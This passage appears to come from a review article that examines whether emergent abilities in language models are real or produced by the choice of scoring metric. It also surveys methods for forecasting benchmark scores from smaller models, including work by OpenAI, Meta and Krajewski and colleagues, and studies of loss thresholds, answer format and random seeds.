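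A larger weakness is the number of models. OpenAI offered four sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Most of the rise on three-digit addition happens over the last step, a 26-fold increase in size. Four data points can show that the small models were improving before exact match registered it, but not whether progress between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was steady or happened mostly in one short stretch.

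### BIG-Bench and LaMDA

Many of the other models with claimed jumps were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. They reasoned that an ability that really appears suddenly should do so under any reasonable scoring rule. For the scores in BIG-Bench, they calculated breakthroughness, the benchmark's measure of abruptness. At most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible emergence. They also found that the emergent abilities Jason Wei had labelled by hand appeared under only four scoring rules. Two of these, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

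That percentage is weaker evidence if the two rules are common. If nine out of ten tasks used them, about nine out of ten jumps would occur under them even if the scoring had no effect. Better evidence comes from tasks that BIG-Bench scores by several rules and where the jump appears under only one of them, which Schaeffer and colleagues say often happens. They also warn that with so many results, some apparent jumps may be due to chance. By their count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families. That makes about 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the number at about a million.

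Schaeffer and colleagues could compare scoring rules directly on Google's LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had published LaMDA's outputs. They picked tasks on which its multiple-choice grade jumped and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This is better evidence than the count of scoring rules, since the models and the questions stay the same. But it covers one family of models, and *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports that thresholds on other tests remain under the Brier score.

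### Making jumps in image models

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the reverse, setting out to produce sudden abilities in image models by changing only the scoring. As far as they knew, nobody had reported such abilities in image models before.

The researchers trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, on a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they set an error limit and measured the share of images that fell below it. For certain limits, that share stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but a jump appeared when the networks got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly. A third type of network showed the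 same pattern with handwritten digits. As with tokens, the probabilities multiply, so a network that is right 50% of the time on one character gets three in a row right 12.5% of the time, and one that is right 90% of the time does so 73% of the time.

Miranda describes this to AIhub as an interventional experiment, one that changes a single factor to show that it causes the effect. The experiment proves that scoring can create a jump where the underlying improvement is smooth, but it cannot show that the jumps in language models arose the same way.

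The image experiments also pose a problem for the explanation of multiple-choice jumps. Classifying a single character is scored all-or-nothing, like choosing an option, yet accuracy rose smoothly. All-or-nothing scoring is evidently not enough to produce a jump when the items differ in difficulty.

### Errors that depend on each other

The formula for exact match treats every token as equally likely to be right, independently of the others. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this is false but say the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

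In arithmetic, models get some tokens right far more often than others. When models learn to multiply numbers of three to five digits, they get the digits at either end of the answer right more than 95% of the time and some middle digits only about 10% of the time, according to *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024). The digits are also not independent. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) had models multiply pairs of five-digit numbers. Meta's Llama 2-13B gave the correct last digit an average probability of 0.13 when it wrote the whole answer itself. The probability rose to 0.43 when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits, even though the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers.

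This does less damage to the formula than one might expect. The probability that a model writes a particular answer is exactly the product of its token probabilities, as long as each of them assumes that the earlier tokens are correct. Loss on the right answer already works this way. For the last digit, the probability that belongs in the product is therefore 0.43, and no assumption of independence is necessary. (This holds when the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities; always picking the likeliest token gives somewhat different scores.)

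A forecaster who knows only the average loss on a test can also be far off, even if the formula is exactly right for each question. Suppose a test has five-token answers, and the model's probability of getting each token right is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.5 on the other half. The model gets 95% of the easy questions and 3% of the hard ones right, for a score of 49%. Putting the average loss into the formula gives 17%.

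The number of tokens can also be misleading. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors on the others become rare as the text gets longer. If an answer of 20 tokens contains two difficult ones, each with a 0.7 chance of being right, and the rest are nearly certain, the model succeeds almost half the time. The simple formula, with 0.7 for every token, gives 0.08%. Arbuzov and colleagues assembled their model from other people's studies and have not measured all its quantities on one benchmark, so it is better grounds for doubting the simple formula than for replacing it. Still, if they are right, a forecaster would have to know how many difficult steps a task contains, which is hard to judge from its length.

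### Gradual does not mean predictable

Gradual change and predictable change can each occur without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Water freezes abruptly, but a thermometer shows when it is about to. A currency can drift slowly for a year in a direction that nobody foresaw. For safety, predictability may matter more. In the LessWrong discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?*, one commenter compared the claim that models will suddenly learn to hack computers competently at 10²⁸ FLOP with the claim that they will do so at some level of compute that nobody can predict. The commenter found the unpredictable case far more worrying, although the jump is equally sudden in both.

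Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, gives the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. A coach who measures the jumps can predict success because the height of the hurdle is known. With language models, people often don't know how high the hurdle is. Barak points out that many real tasks require success at several smaller ones, and that nobody may know how to break the task down until a model has solved it. Even someone who could forecast a model's loss perfectly might therefore be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

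Even when people know the steps, small errors in a forecast can matter a lot. Suppose a developer predicts that the next model will get each token right with probability 0.95, and the true figure is 0.97. On answers of 20 tokens, the predicted score is 36% and the actual score is 54%. On answers of 100 tokens, the scores are 0.6% and 4.8%, so the model succeeds eight times as often as the developer expected. A forecast of edit distance would have looked reasonably good in both cases.

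Critics also questioned whether partial credit measures the right thing. Wei replies to the paper in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and nothing else. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei considers any rule for giving it partial credit arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, treats 37 and 98 as equally wrong if every digit is a token, because each has one wrong digit. Miranda counters that teachers give partial credit to a pupil who forgets to carry a one, and nobody concludes that the pupil can't do mathematics. Both points are fair, since partial credit is useful for finding out whether a model is getting better at addition, and exact match for finding out whether anyone can rely on its sums.

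Wei also denies that a smoother measure always exists. On a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, even the loss has a large kink. On some tasks, scores get worse over several model sizes before rising sharply, and Wei doubts that any change of measure would make such a curve predictable. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that some jumps remain even when a task has only one step or the measure is continuous. If so, even the claim that change is gradual holds only for some abilities.

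Another objection is that once the results are in, someone can always find a scale on which a rising curve looks straight. Commenters on LessWrong complained that researchers had chosen accuracy before anybody knew how it would change with model size, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance afterwards, to explain jumps that had already happened. Another commenter replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, and made the testable prediction that edit distance and Brier scores would keep improving without jumps on most benchmarks. Two and a half years after the paper, a sceptic in the same discussion asked what anyone had successfully predicted with the new measures, and nobody there gave an example.

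Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made much the same point to Quanta Magazine, saying that the paper does not explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly or when, "so in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable". Berti and colleagues ask whether an ability should still count as emergent if it appears abruptly on a pass-or-fail measure but improves continuously on a finer one. Under Wei and colleagues' definition it can, if nobody could have extrapolated it from smaller models.

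Schaeffer and colleagues have stated their position more strongly in interviews than in their published paper. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and said of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". In the paper, they write that some of the claimed abilities appear to be mirages, that language models may still have emergent ones, and that some jumps could be real while others come from the scoring. Their experiments support this more cautious position. They found hidden progress in small models on particular tasks, but every jump in language models that they examined had already happened, so the experiments did not require predicting where one would occur.

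For forecasting, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous measures, or much larger tests when exact match is necessary. Wei agrees that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it made exact-match scores predictable. To check this, he suggests using the losses and scores of small models to predict the loss of a much larger one, then converting that loss into an exact-match score before testing the larger model. When Wei replied to the paper in 2023, he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked.

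## The view that scores follow curves that can be extrapolated

Wei had asked for someone to forecast a large model's score before testing it. OpenAI did this for part of GPT-4's programming ability in 2023, and other developers have published forecasts since. Forecasters do not need to settle whether abilities appear suddenly. Krajewski and colleagues, for example, accept that some jumps may be artefacts of scoring and others real breaks tied to loss. They claim that once models score somewhat above chance, scores follow a curve with so few free parameters that results from small models are enough to fit it.

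The methods follow much the same procedure and differ mainly in how they rescale the scores. A forecaster trains a series of small models with the recipe planned for the large one and tests them all. The forecaster then rescales the scores so that the S-shaped curve becomes simpler, ideally a straight line, extends the curve to the large model's compute, and converts the result back into a score.

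### GPT-4 and HumanEval

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a training run of GPT-4's size is too large for trial and error, so OpenAI wanted training methods that behave predictably at every scale. The company first forecast GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code, using models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the forecast was accurate. It then tried to forecast results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work.

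OpenAI found that the pass rates of smaller models roughly followed

−(mean of ln pass rate) = a / C^k

where a and k are positive constants and the mean is over problems. Averaging logarithms gives a different result from averaging pass rates. Suppose a model passes one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 0.1%. The ordinary average is 45%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 3%. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% on a hard problem counts for as much as going from 40% to 80% on an easier one, so the measure picks up early progress that the usual score would miss.

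This only works if every pass rate is above zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. At a pass rate of 0.1%, a model needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. It also left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them, so that each forecast covered problems of similar difficulty.

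OpenAI registered its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training finished, using only information available before training began. For the third-easiest bucket of problems, the forecast based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest bucket.

Registering the forecasts answers one complaint about edit distance, that researchers chose it after seeing the jumps. But the forecasts exclude the 15 problems most relevant to concerns about emergence, which small models could rarely or never solve. OpenAI supposed that the same law holds for those problems but had no way to measure it. The report plots only one bucket and gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. It also contains no forecast of GPT-4's ordinary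 HumanEval score, which was 67%. An average of logarithms, converted back to a pass rate, can never exceed the ordinary average, so an accurate forecast of this kind gives a minimum for the average pass rate on the problems it covers.

OpenAI also reported a task on which extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

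Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had argued that jumps come from the scoring method, later worked with Noam Levi to test a similar law on open models in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025). They used Pythia, a family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and forecast how the one trained with the most compute would do on school mathematics. They took the logarithm of the average pass rate and added a constant for failures that no amount of compute would remove. The forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. OpenAI had forecast across a factor of 1,000 in compute, but on problems chosen because small models could sometimes solve them.

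Schaeffer and colleagues could also raise weak models' scores above zero by giving them more attempts and counting a problem as solved if any attempt worked. With few attempts, the fitted constant was about 2, which would cap the pass rate near 14% (e⁻² = 0.135) however large the model. With 100 attempts, the constant was practically zero. However, more attempts did not let them forecast from models further below the target model in scale. With 10,000 attempts per problem, they still needed models within a factor of about 30 of the target.

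### Llama 3 and the two-stage forecast

In 2024, Meta used a different, two-stage method to forecast the test accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Meta used compute to predict the model's loss on the test's correct answers, then used that loss to predict accuracy. Wei had suggested a similar method that used the loss on ordinary text.

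For the first stage, Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and picked out the best model size for each amount of compute. It measured the loss that these models incurred on the right answers to ARC-Challenge, adjusted for answer length, and fitted a straight-line relation to compute. The second stage used a logistic curve:

accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + e^(s(L − L₀)))

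Here L is the loss on the right answers, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the curve's lowest and highest values, and s is the curve's steepness. Meta extended the line to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, read off the loss, and used the curve to convert it to a predicted accuracy, which was slightly lower than the large model's actual accuracy.

The largest run in the first stage used 3,800 times less compute than the target, which makes this one of the longest published extrapolations. For the second stage, Meta also fitted the logistic curve to its older Llama 2 models. The largest of these has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 45 times less compute than the target. In Barak's analogy, Meta used small models to forecast how high the athlete would jump, but relied partly on larger models to estimate the height of the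 hurdle. A developer whose model is the first of its size has no older models this close to the target to use. Meta also showed the result for only one benchmark, on which small models already make some progress.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, reduced the compute the method needs and tried it on eight multiple-choice tests. For their "ladder" of 16 small runs, they trained models of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the amount of text that Hoffmann and colleagues' rule recommends. For the first stage, they applied Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for ordinary loss to the loss on the right answers. The formula treats parameters and tokens separately. This matters because developers now often train a model on far more text than the rule recommends, and total compute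 alone can't distinguish such a model from a larger one trained on less. The second stage was again a logistic curve.

The targets were a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder used less than 1% of the targets' combined compute, and the larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. Bhagia and colleagues forecast the accuracy of both targets to within 2 points on four tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The average error over all eight tests was about 4 points. The worst forecasts were for ARC-Challenge, the test on which Meta's forecast had been accurate. They were about 17% below the actual accuracy in relative terms.

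Their method depended on several choices. They computed a model's loss on the text of each answer option and counted the option with the lowest loss as its answer. The more usual format, in which the model picks a letter from a list, would have left every model in the ladder near chance, because models learn that format only at several billion parameters. They also added an invented data point, a loss of 0 with an accuracy of 100%, because small models were too weak on some tests to show where the curve levels off, so the ceiling was partly an assumption. They left out two tests on which loss and accuracy were too noisy. The more a small model's loss on a test fluctuated near the end of training, the worse the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model tended to be (a correlation of 0.82).

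### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. An error in the forecast loss carries over into the second stage, where the steep part of the logistic curve can enlarge it. They propose a law with only two adjustable numbers, A and α:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

Accuracy here is the score adjusted for chance. The law has the same form as OpenAI's law for HumanEval, but it applies to the average score of a whole benchmark.

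Suppose −ln(accuracy) is 8 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. This corresponds to α = 0.30, close to the fitted value of about 0.29 for HellaSwag. The table gives each model's accuracy and the score it would get on four-option questions. The last column gives values from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted through the accuracies of 14% and 37%.

| Compute | −ln(accuracy) | Accuracy | Score with four options | Logistic curve |
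|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% | 25.0% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.8% | 26.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 2 | 14% | 35% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 53% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 70% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 0.25 | 78% | 83% | 89% |

A quantity that halves at every step produces an S-shaped curve called a Gompertz curve. It is steepest at 37%, whereas the logistic curve is steepest at 50%, and it leaves the floor quickly and approaches the top slowly. Suppose two forecasters measured the same scores of 14% and 37%, and one fitted a logistic curve while the other fitted a Gompertz curve. They would disagree by 7 points about a model with ten times more compute and by 11 points about one with a hundred times more, and they could not tell from their two measurements who was right.

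The table also shows why the lowest scores make forecasts unreliable. If the 1.8% had by chance been measured as 1%, −ln(accuracy) would be 4.6 instead of 4. A curve through that point and the 14% would then forecast 42% and 69% for the next two models, rather than 37% and 61%. A measured score of zero could not go into the formula. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance.

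They ran 130 training experiments. For the main test, they fitted the law to models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, all on about 20 tokens per parameter, and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks, ranging from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good results, but the forecasts extrapolated over a much smaller increase in compute than Meta's or OpenAI's.

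On the same models, Krajewski and colleagues also tried two-stage forecasts, with a straight line or a logistic curve as the second stage. The average errors were 4.4 and 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. These averages cover five multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison seems to leave out mathematics and code. It also covers only the 6.7-fold step, so it does not show which method would work best over a factor of several thousand. Direct prediction can also fail. When Bhagia and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from parameters and tokens in a single step, they were off by more than 30 points on average.

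A second test supports the direct law more strongly. Krajewski and colleagues varied the cut-off between the models they fitted and the models they forecast, and counted a forecast as a success if its relative error was below 10%. The direct law began to succeed when the fitted models were still fairly small, while the two-stage methods needed much larger ones. The size needed depended on the benchmark, and even the direct law was unreliable when the fitted models were too small. A forecaster who does not yet have the larger model can't easily check whether the fitted models are large enough.

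The researchers have no theory of why benchmark scores should follow this law, and there is reason to expect that they follow it only approximately. For example, a benchmark might have two problems that each follow the law exactly, with −ln(pass rate) starting at 1 for the easy problem and 6 for the hard one, and halving for both with every tenfold increase in compute. The average pass rate would then go from 19% to 33%, 50% and 68%. A forecaster who fit the law to the first two averages would predict 48% instead of 50% for the third, and 61% instead of 68% for the fourth. OpenAI's average of logarithms avoids this error, because if every problem follows the law with the same exponent, that average does too.

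The law's constants are also specific to one set of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained models on ordinary web text alone, the law still fitted eight benchmarks well, but scores on mathematics and code stayed at chance. They tested models straight after training on text, so later instruction training or reinforcement learning could change the scores. Other researchers have fitted separate curves to those later stages.

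### Adding a break

A more flexible formula comes from Ethan Caballero and colleagues, who introduced it in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws smoothly, and the points where one gives way to the next are its breaks. With one break it is

score = a + b × C^(−c₀) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The curve eventually approaches the level a, and b sets how far below a it starts. The exponent is c₀ before the break, which occurs at compute d, and it changes by c₁ there. The constant f controls how gradual the change is, and a small f gives a sharp bend. For a test on which small models only guess, c₀ is 0 and b is the chance level minus a.

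If c₀ = 0 and c₁ × f = 1, this formula reduces to a logistic function with midpoint d, slope 1/f and ceiling a. Other values give lopsided curves, and adding breaks allows it to describe plateaus, second rises or declines. Caballero and colleagues report in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that a few breaks are usually enough and that the formula extrapolates accurately.

The formula with a break leaves more room for error because it has six numbers to estimate, while the direct law has two. In Krajewski and colleagues' main test, the average error was 2.5 points with one break and 2.0 with the direct law. But each formula was better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the averages mostly reflect a few large misses. On ARC-Easy, for instance, the formula with a break was off by 5.6 points and the direct law by 1.9. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, the errors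 were 0.4 and 2.6.

The two formulas differ far more beyond the range of the test. With the constants that Krajewski and colleagues published for ARC-Challenge, both give an accuracy of about 56% for their largest model, which used 3.8 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the direct law gives 72% and the formula with a break gives 59%, its maximum at any amount of compute. The fitted break is at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more compute than any model in the study used, so nobody had observed it. GPT-4 scored 96.3% on ARC-Challenge with 25 solved examples in the prompt, so the questions do not limit accuracy to 59%. On GSM8K, the same formula has a ceiling of 152%. These absurd ceilings did little harm in the test because the models were still far from them.

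The direct law avoids such results by assuming that accuracy eventually reaches 100%, but benchmarks with faulty questions have a lower limit. Krajewski and colleagues tried adding a constant for this:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α + E

The highest possible accuracy is then e^(−E). On HellaSwag, the fitted limit was 91% of the adjusted scale, and the average error fell from 3.0 points to 0.8. On WebQS, a set of trivia questions, the fitted limit was 51%, which the researchers think is probably wrong because their models still scored too far below the true limit to reveal it. The error still fell, from 1.7 points to 0.3, so an accurate short-range forecast does not mean the fitted limit is right.

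### A forecast from 2026

Developers also use these curves to decide which model to train. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested a network that gains layers partway through training. They wanted to know how large it had to be to match the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on CORE, an average score across 22 tasks, where 0 is chance performance and 1 is perfect accuracy.

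The forecast used the two-stage method on each task separately, combining a fitted power law from compute to the loss on the right answers with a fitted logistic curve from that loss to accuracy. Most of the small models were trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. The curves were extrapolated to a model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, about eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The predicted CORE score was 0.3837. The model scored 0.3865, close to the 0.3852 estimated for GPT-3, which used about twenty times as much compute.

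An error of 0.3 points is very small, but an average is easier to forecast than its parts because errors on single tasks can cancel out. Krajewski and colleagues saw the same thing when they forecast the average of ten benchmarks with an error of only 1.2 points. The 0.3-point error also comes from a single forecast for one model, and the random choice of examples in the prompts alone moves the score by about 0.15 points.

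Chen and colleagues also could not fit five of the 22 tasks, because small models scored less than 2 points above chance on them or their scores showed no consistent rise. They estimated the full CORE score by multiplying the average forecast for the other 17 tasks by 0.869. This assumes that the average score on the five omitted tasks will stay at about 42% of the average on the rest. If one of the five had suddenly become easy for the larger model, the curves would not have predicted it, and CORE would have risen by at most a few points.

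### Forecasts without a fixed formula

Some researchers doubt that any one formula can describe all tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points to tasks on which scores level off early or get worse with scale, and replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the score histories of published models. The network predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2.0%, compared with 3.6% for logistic curves. However, forecasters can no longer see what assumptions underlie the prediction, and the network still needs a score history. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) objects instead that a single best-fitting curve hides how uncertain its extension is. The ARC-Challenge forecasts of 59% and 72% illustrate this problem.

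Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, accept that fitted curves work when test results are plentiful and models already score above chance. But they argue that forecasts are most valuable when neither condition holds, as with hard reasoning problems that every small model fails, and they cite research in which only a minority of fitted curves extrapolated reliably. Their own method measures how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's written solution, which gives a usable number even when the model cannot solve the problem. Across an 18-fold increase in compute, its forecasts had roughly half the error of those based on loss or compute.

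## Whether jumps survive continuous scoring and repeated training

If scoring alone causes the jumps, they should disappear when researchers rescore the same models with a metric that changes gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this for GPT-3's arithmetic and for several LaMDA tasks, but they had only a few models from each family. Later researchers trained their own models and saved copies during training, so they could track progress in much finer steps. Some also trained the same model many times, because a plot with one model per size cannot show whether a jump comes from size or from chance.

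### A threshold in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues looked for thresholds in loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and gave each copy twelve tests. On each test, the results of all three models fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tests they did not when plotted against compute. A small model trained for a long time scored about the same as a large one trained briefly if their losses were equal.

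On eight tests, including HellaSwag and a set of trivia questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam set called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of those problems. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, the largest with about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and all of them stayed close to chance on the same four tests, so a forecaster with only those models would have had no trend to extrapolate on these tests.

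Du and colleagues therefore call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. As a formula,

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls. More parameters or more text lower the loss, so a threshold in loss also appears as a threshold in size or compute, which would account for many of the cases that Wei and colleagues collected. The formula does not require f to be steep. In the published plots the scores climb gradually once loss is below 2.2, so the curve bends there without jumping. That is little comfort to a forecaster, since it is still flat on the left.

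A known loss threshold would be quite informative. If loss falls with compute at the rate Kaplan and colleagues found, an error of 0.05 in a threshold of 2.2 changes the compute estimate by a factor of about 1.6. But Du and colleagues located the threshold only after their models had crossed it. The figure of 2.2 also does not apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer tokenizes it.

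To test whether the scoring method had created the threshold, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. They also tried the Brier score, the squared-error measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. It began to improve well before loss reached 2.2.

That improvement need not be hidden progress, because a Brier score can improve without any knowledge of the answers. On four-option questions, a model that is always certain the answer is A is right a quarter of the time and has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model can tell right options from wrong ones, and the models reached that level at about the same loss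 at which their accuracy began to rise.

Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. They infer from the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest model beat uniform guessing on the four tasks, and the smaller models improved smoothly by becoming less confident in wrong answers. This is a guess about how another team calculated a plot, but it weakens some of the better evidence for the scoring view.

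The evidence from Du and colleagues also has a gap, because they report only exact-match scores for GSM8K. Of their four tests, GSM8K is the one with long answers marked by exact match, and the view that scoring causes the jumps is most convincing for tests of that kind. Their result therefore counts against scoring as the cause on multiple-choice exams but leaves the question open for mathematics problems.

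### The same questions in another format

A model can also fail a multiple-choice exam because it hasn't learned how such exams work. In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens each and tested them on MMLU in two formats. In the standard format, the model picks a letter from a list of options. In the cloze format, the model sees no list, and the evaluator compares its loss on the text of each option, as Bhagia and colleagues did.

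The models averaged 25.9% in the standard format, which is about chance, and 37.5% in the cloze format. They could identify some correct answers but could not yet match them to their letters. Their cloze scores rose steadily during training, while their standard scores fluctuated around chance.

Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. At around 800 billion tokens, its standard score jumped and overtook its cloze score. That is about 6 × 10²² FLOP by the usual estimate, which falls between Wei and colleagues' models that scored at chance on MMLU and those that scored above it, a range where they had no models. Continuous scoring did not remove the jump, which appeared both in accuracy and in the probability given to the right answer. Switching to the cloze format would have removed it, because the same model's cloze score rose steadily on the same questions.

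Much of the MMLU jump may therefore come from learning to answer with a letter. The model does seem to acquire this ability suddenly, and the ability is real, but it is much narrower than knowledge of 57 subjects. Larger models score higher in the standard format than in the cloze format (78.7% against 60.6% for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters), so a forecaster cannot simply replace one with the other. Across 70 models, though, scores in the two formats had a correlation of 0.92.

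Format probably does not explain all of the threshold that Du and colleagues found. GSM8K has no answer letters to choose from, yet its scores began to rise at the same loss, and a reading-comprehension test with a prompt much like MMLU's improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference between the reading test and MMLU to difficulty, because the reading test supplies the passage that contains the answer. They did not try MMLU in the cloze format, which would have shown how much their models knew before loss fell to 2.2.

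### Training the same model hundreds of times

Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random values and shuffles the training text. A number called the random seed determines both the values and the order of the text, so a different seed produces a somewhat different model. Developers rarely train a large model with more than one seed. Zhao and colleagues argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this habit has misled both sides of the dispute.

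They worked mainly with transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. In one task, the models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The models wrote the answer backwards and were given hints about which digits line up, which made the task feasible. In another task, the models learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 numbers and were then tested on sequences of 60. The researchers trained 200 models of each size for addition and 250 of each size for counting.

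At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one of models that failed almost completely and one of models that mostly succeeded. Larger models were more often in the successful cluster. For addition, the share of models that got more than 20% right rose gradually over most of the size range, and so did the average score of those models. The most common score, however, jumped from near zero to a high value at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. A developer who trains one model per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, and so will see a jump.

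Single training runs can be misleading. Suppose many developers each train one model at each of five sizes, and the chances of success are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. About 57% of the developers will see a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of four places. About 41% will see the score go up and down as models grow. Most developers would therefore report an emergent ability, and they would disagree about where it emerges, even though the chance of success rises steadily with size.

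Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve among models trained in the same way. They used the breakthroughness and linearity measures from BIG-Bench to pick out one random seed whose scores on the counting task jumped and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. A larger model needs a different set of random starting values, so a seed has no consistent meaning across sizes and each curve is a series of separate draws.

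Exact-match scoring could have produced the two clusters by exaggerating moderate differences in error rates, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure of error. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any token of the right answer, then averaged over problems. The two clusters remained. On the scoring view, models of the same size should differ only moderately in loss and form a single cluster, so the view is wrong about individual models on this task. It is still right that something improves gradually, namely the probability that a training run succeeds.

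There was also a real threshold, which Zhao and colleagues call the minimum capacity, well below the size at which most runs succeed. Highly successful addition models first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. In the counting task, every single-layer model failed on sequences longer than those it had trained on, however wide it was, although these models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. A developer who trains only one model per size could easily overestimate the minimum capacity, because most runs fail at the smallest sizes that have enough capacity.

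Increasing scale sometimes made success less likely. As the researchers widened the counting models, the average score fell and then rose. It fell only because fewer models succeeded, while those that did succeed kept getting better throughout. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, models with three layers clustered around 70%, while most models with six layers scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, but which one depended on the seed.

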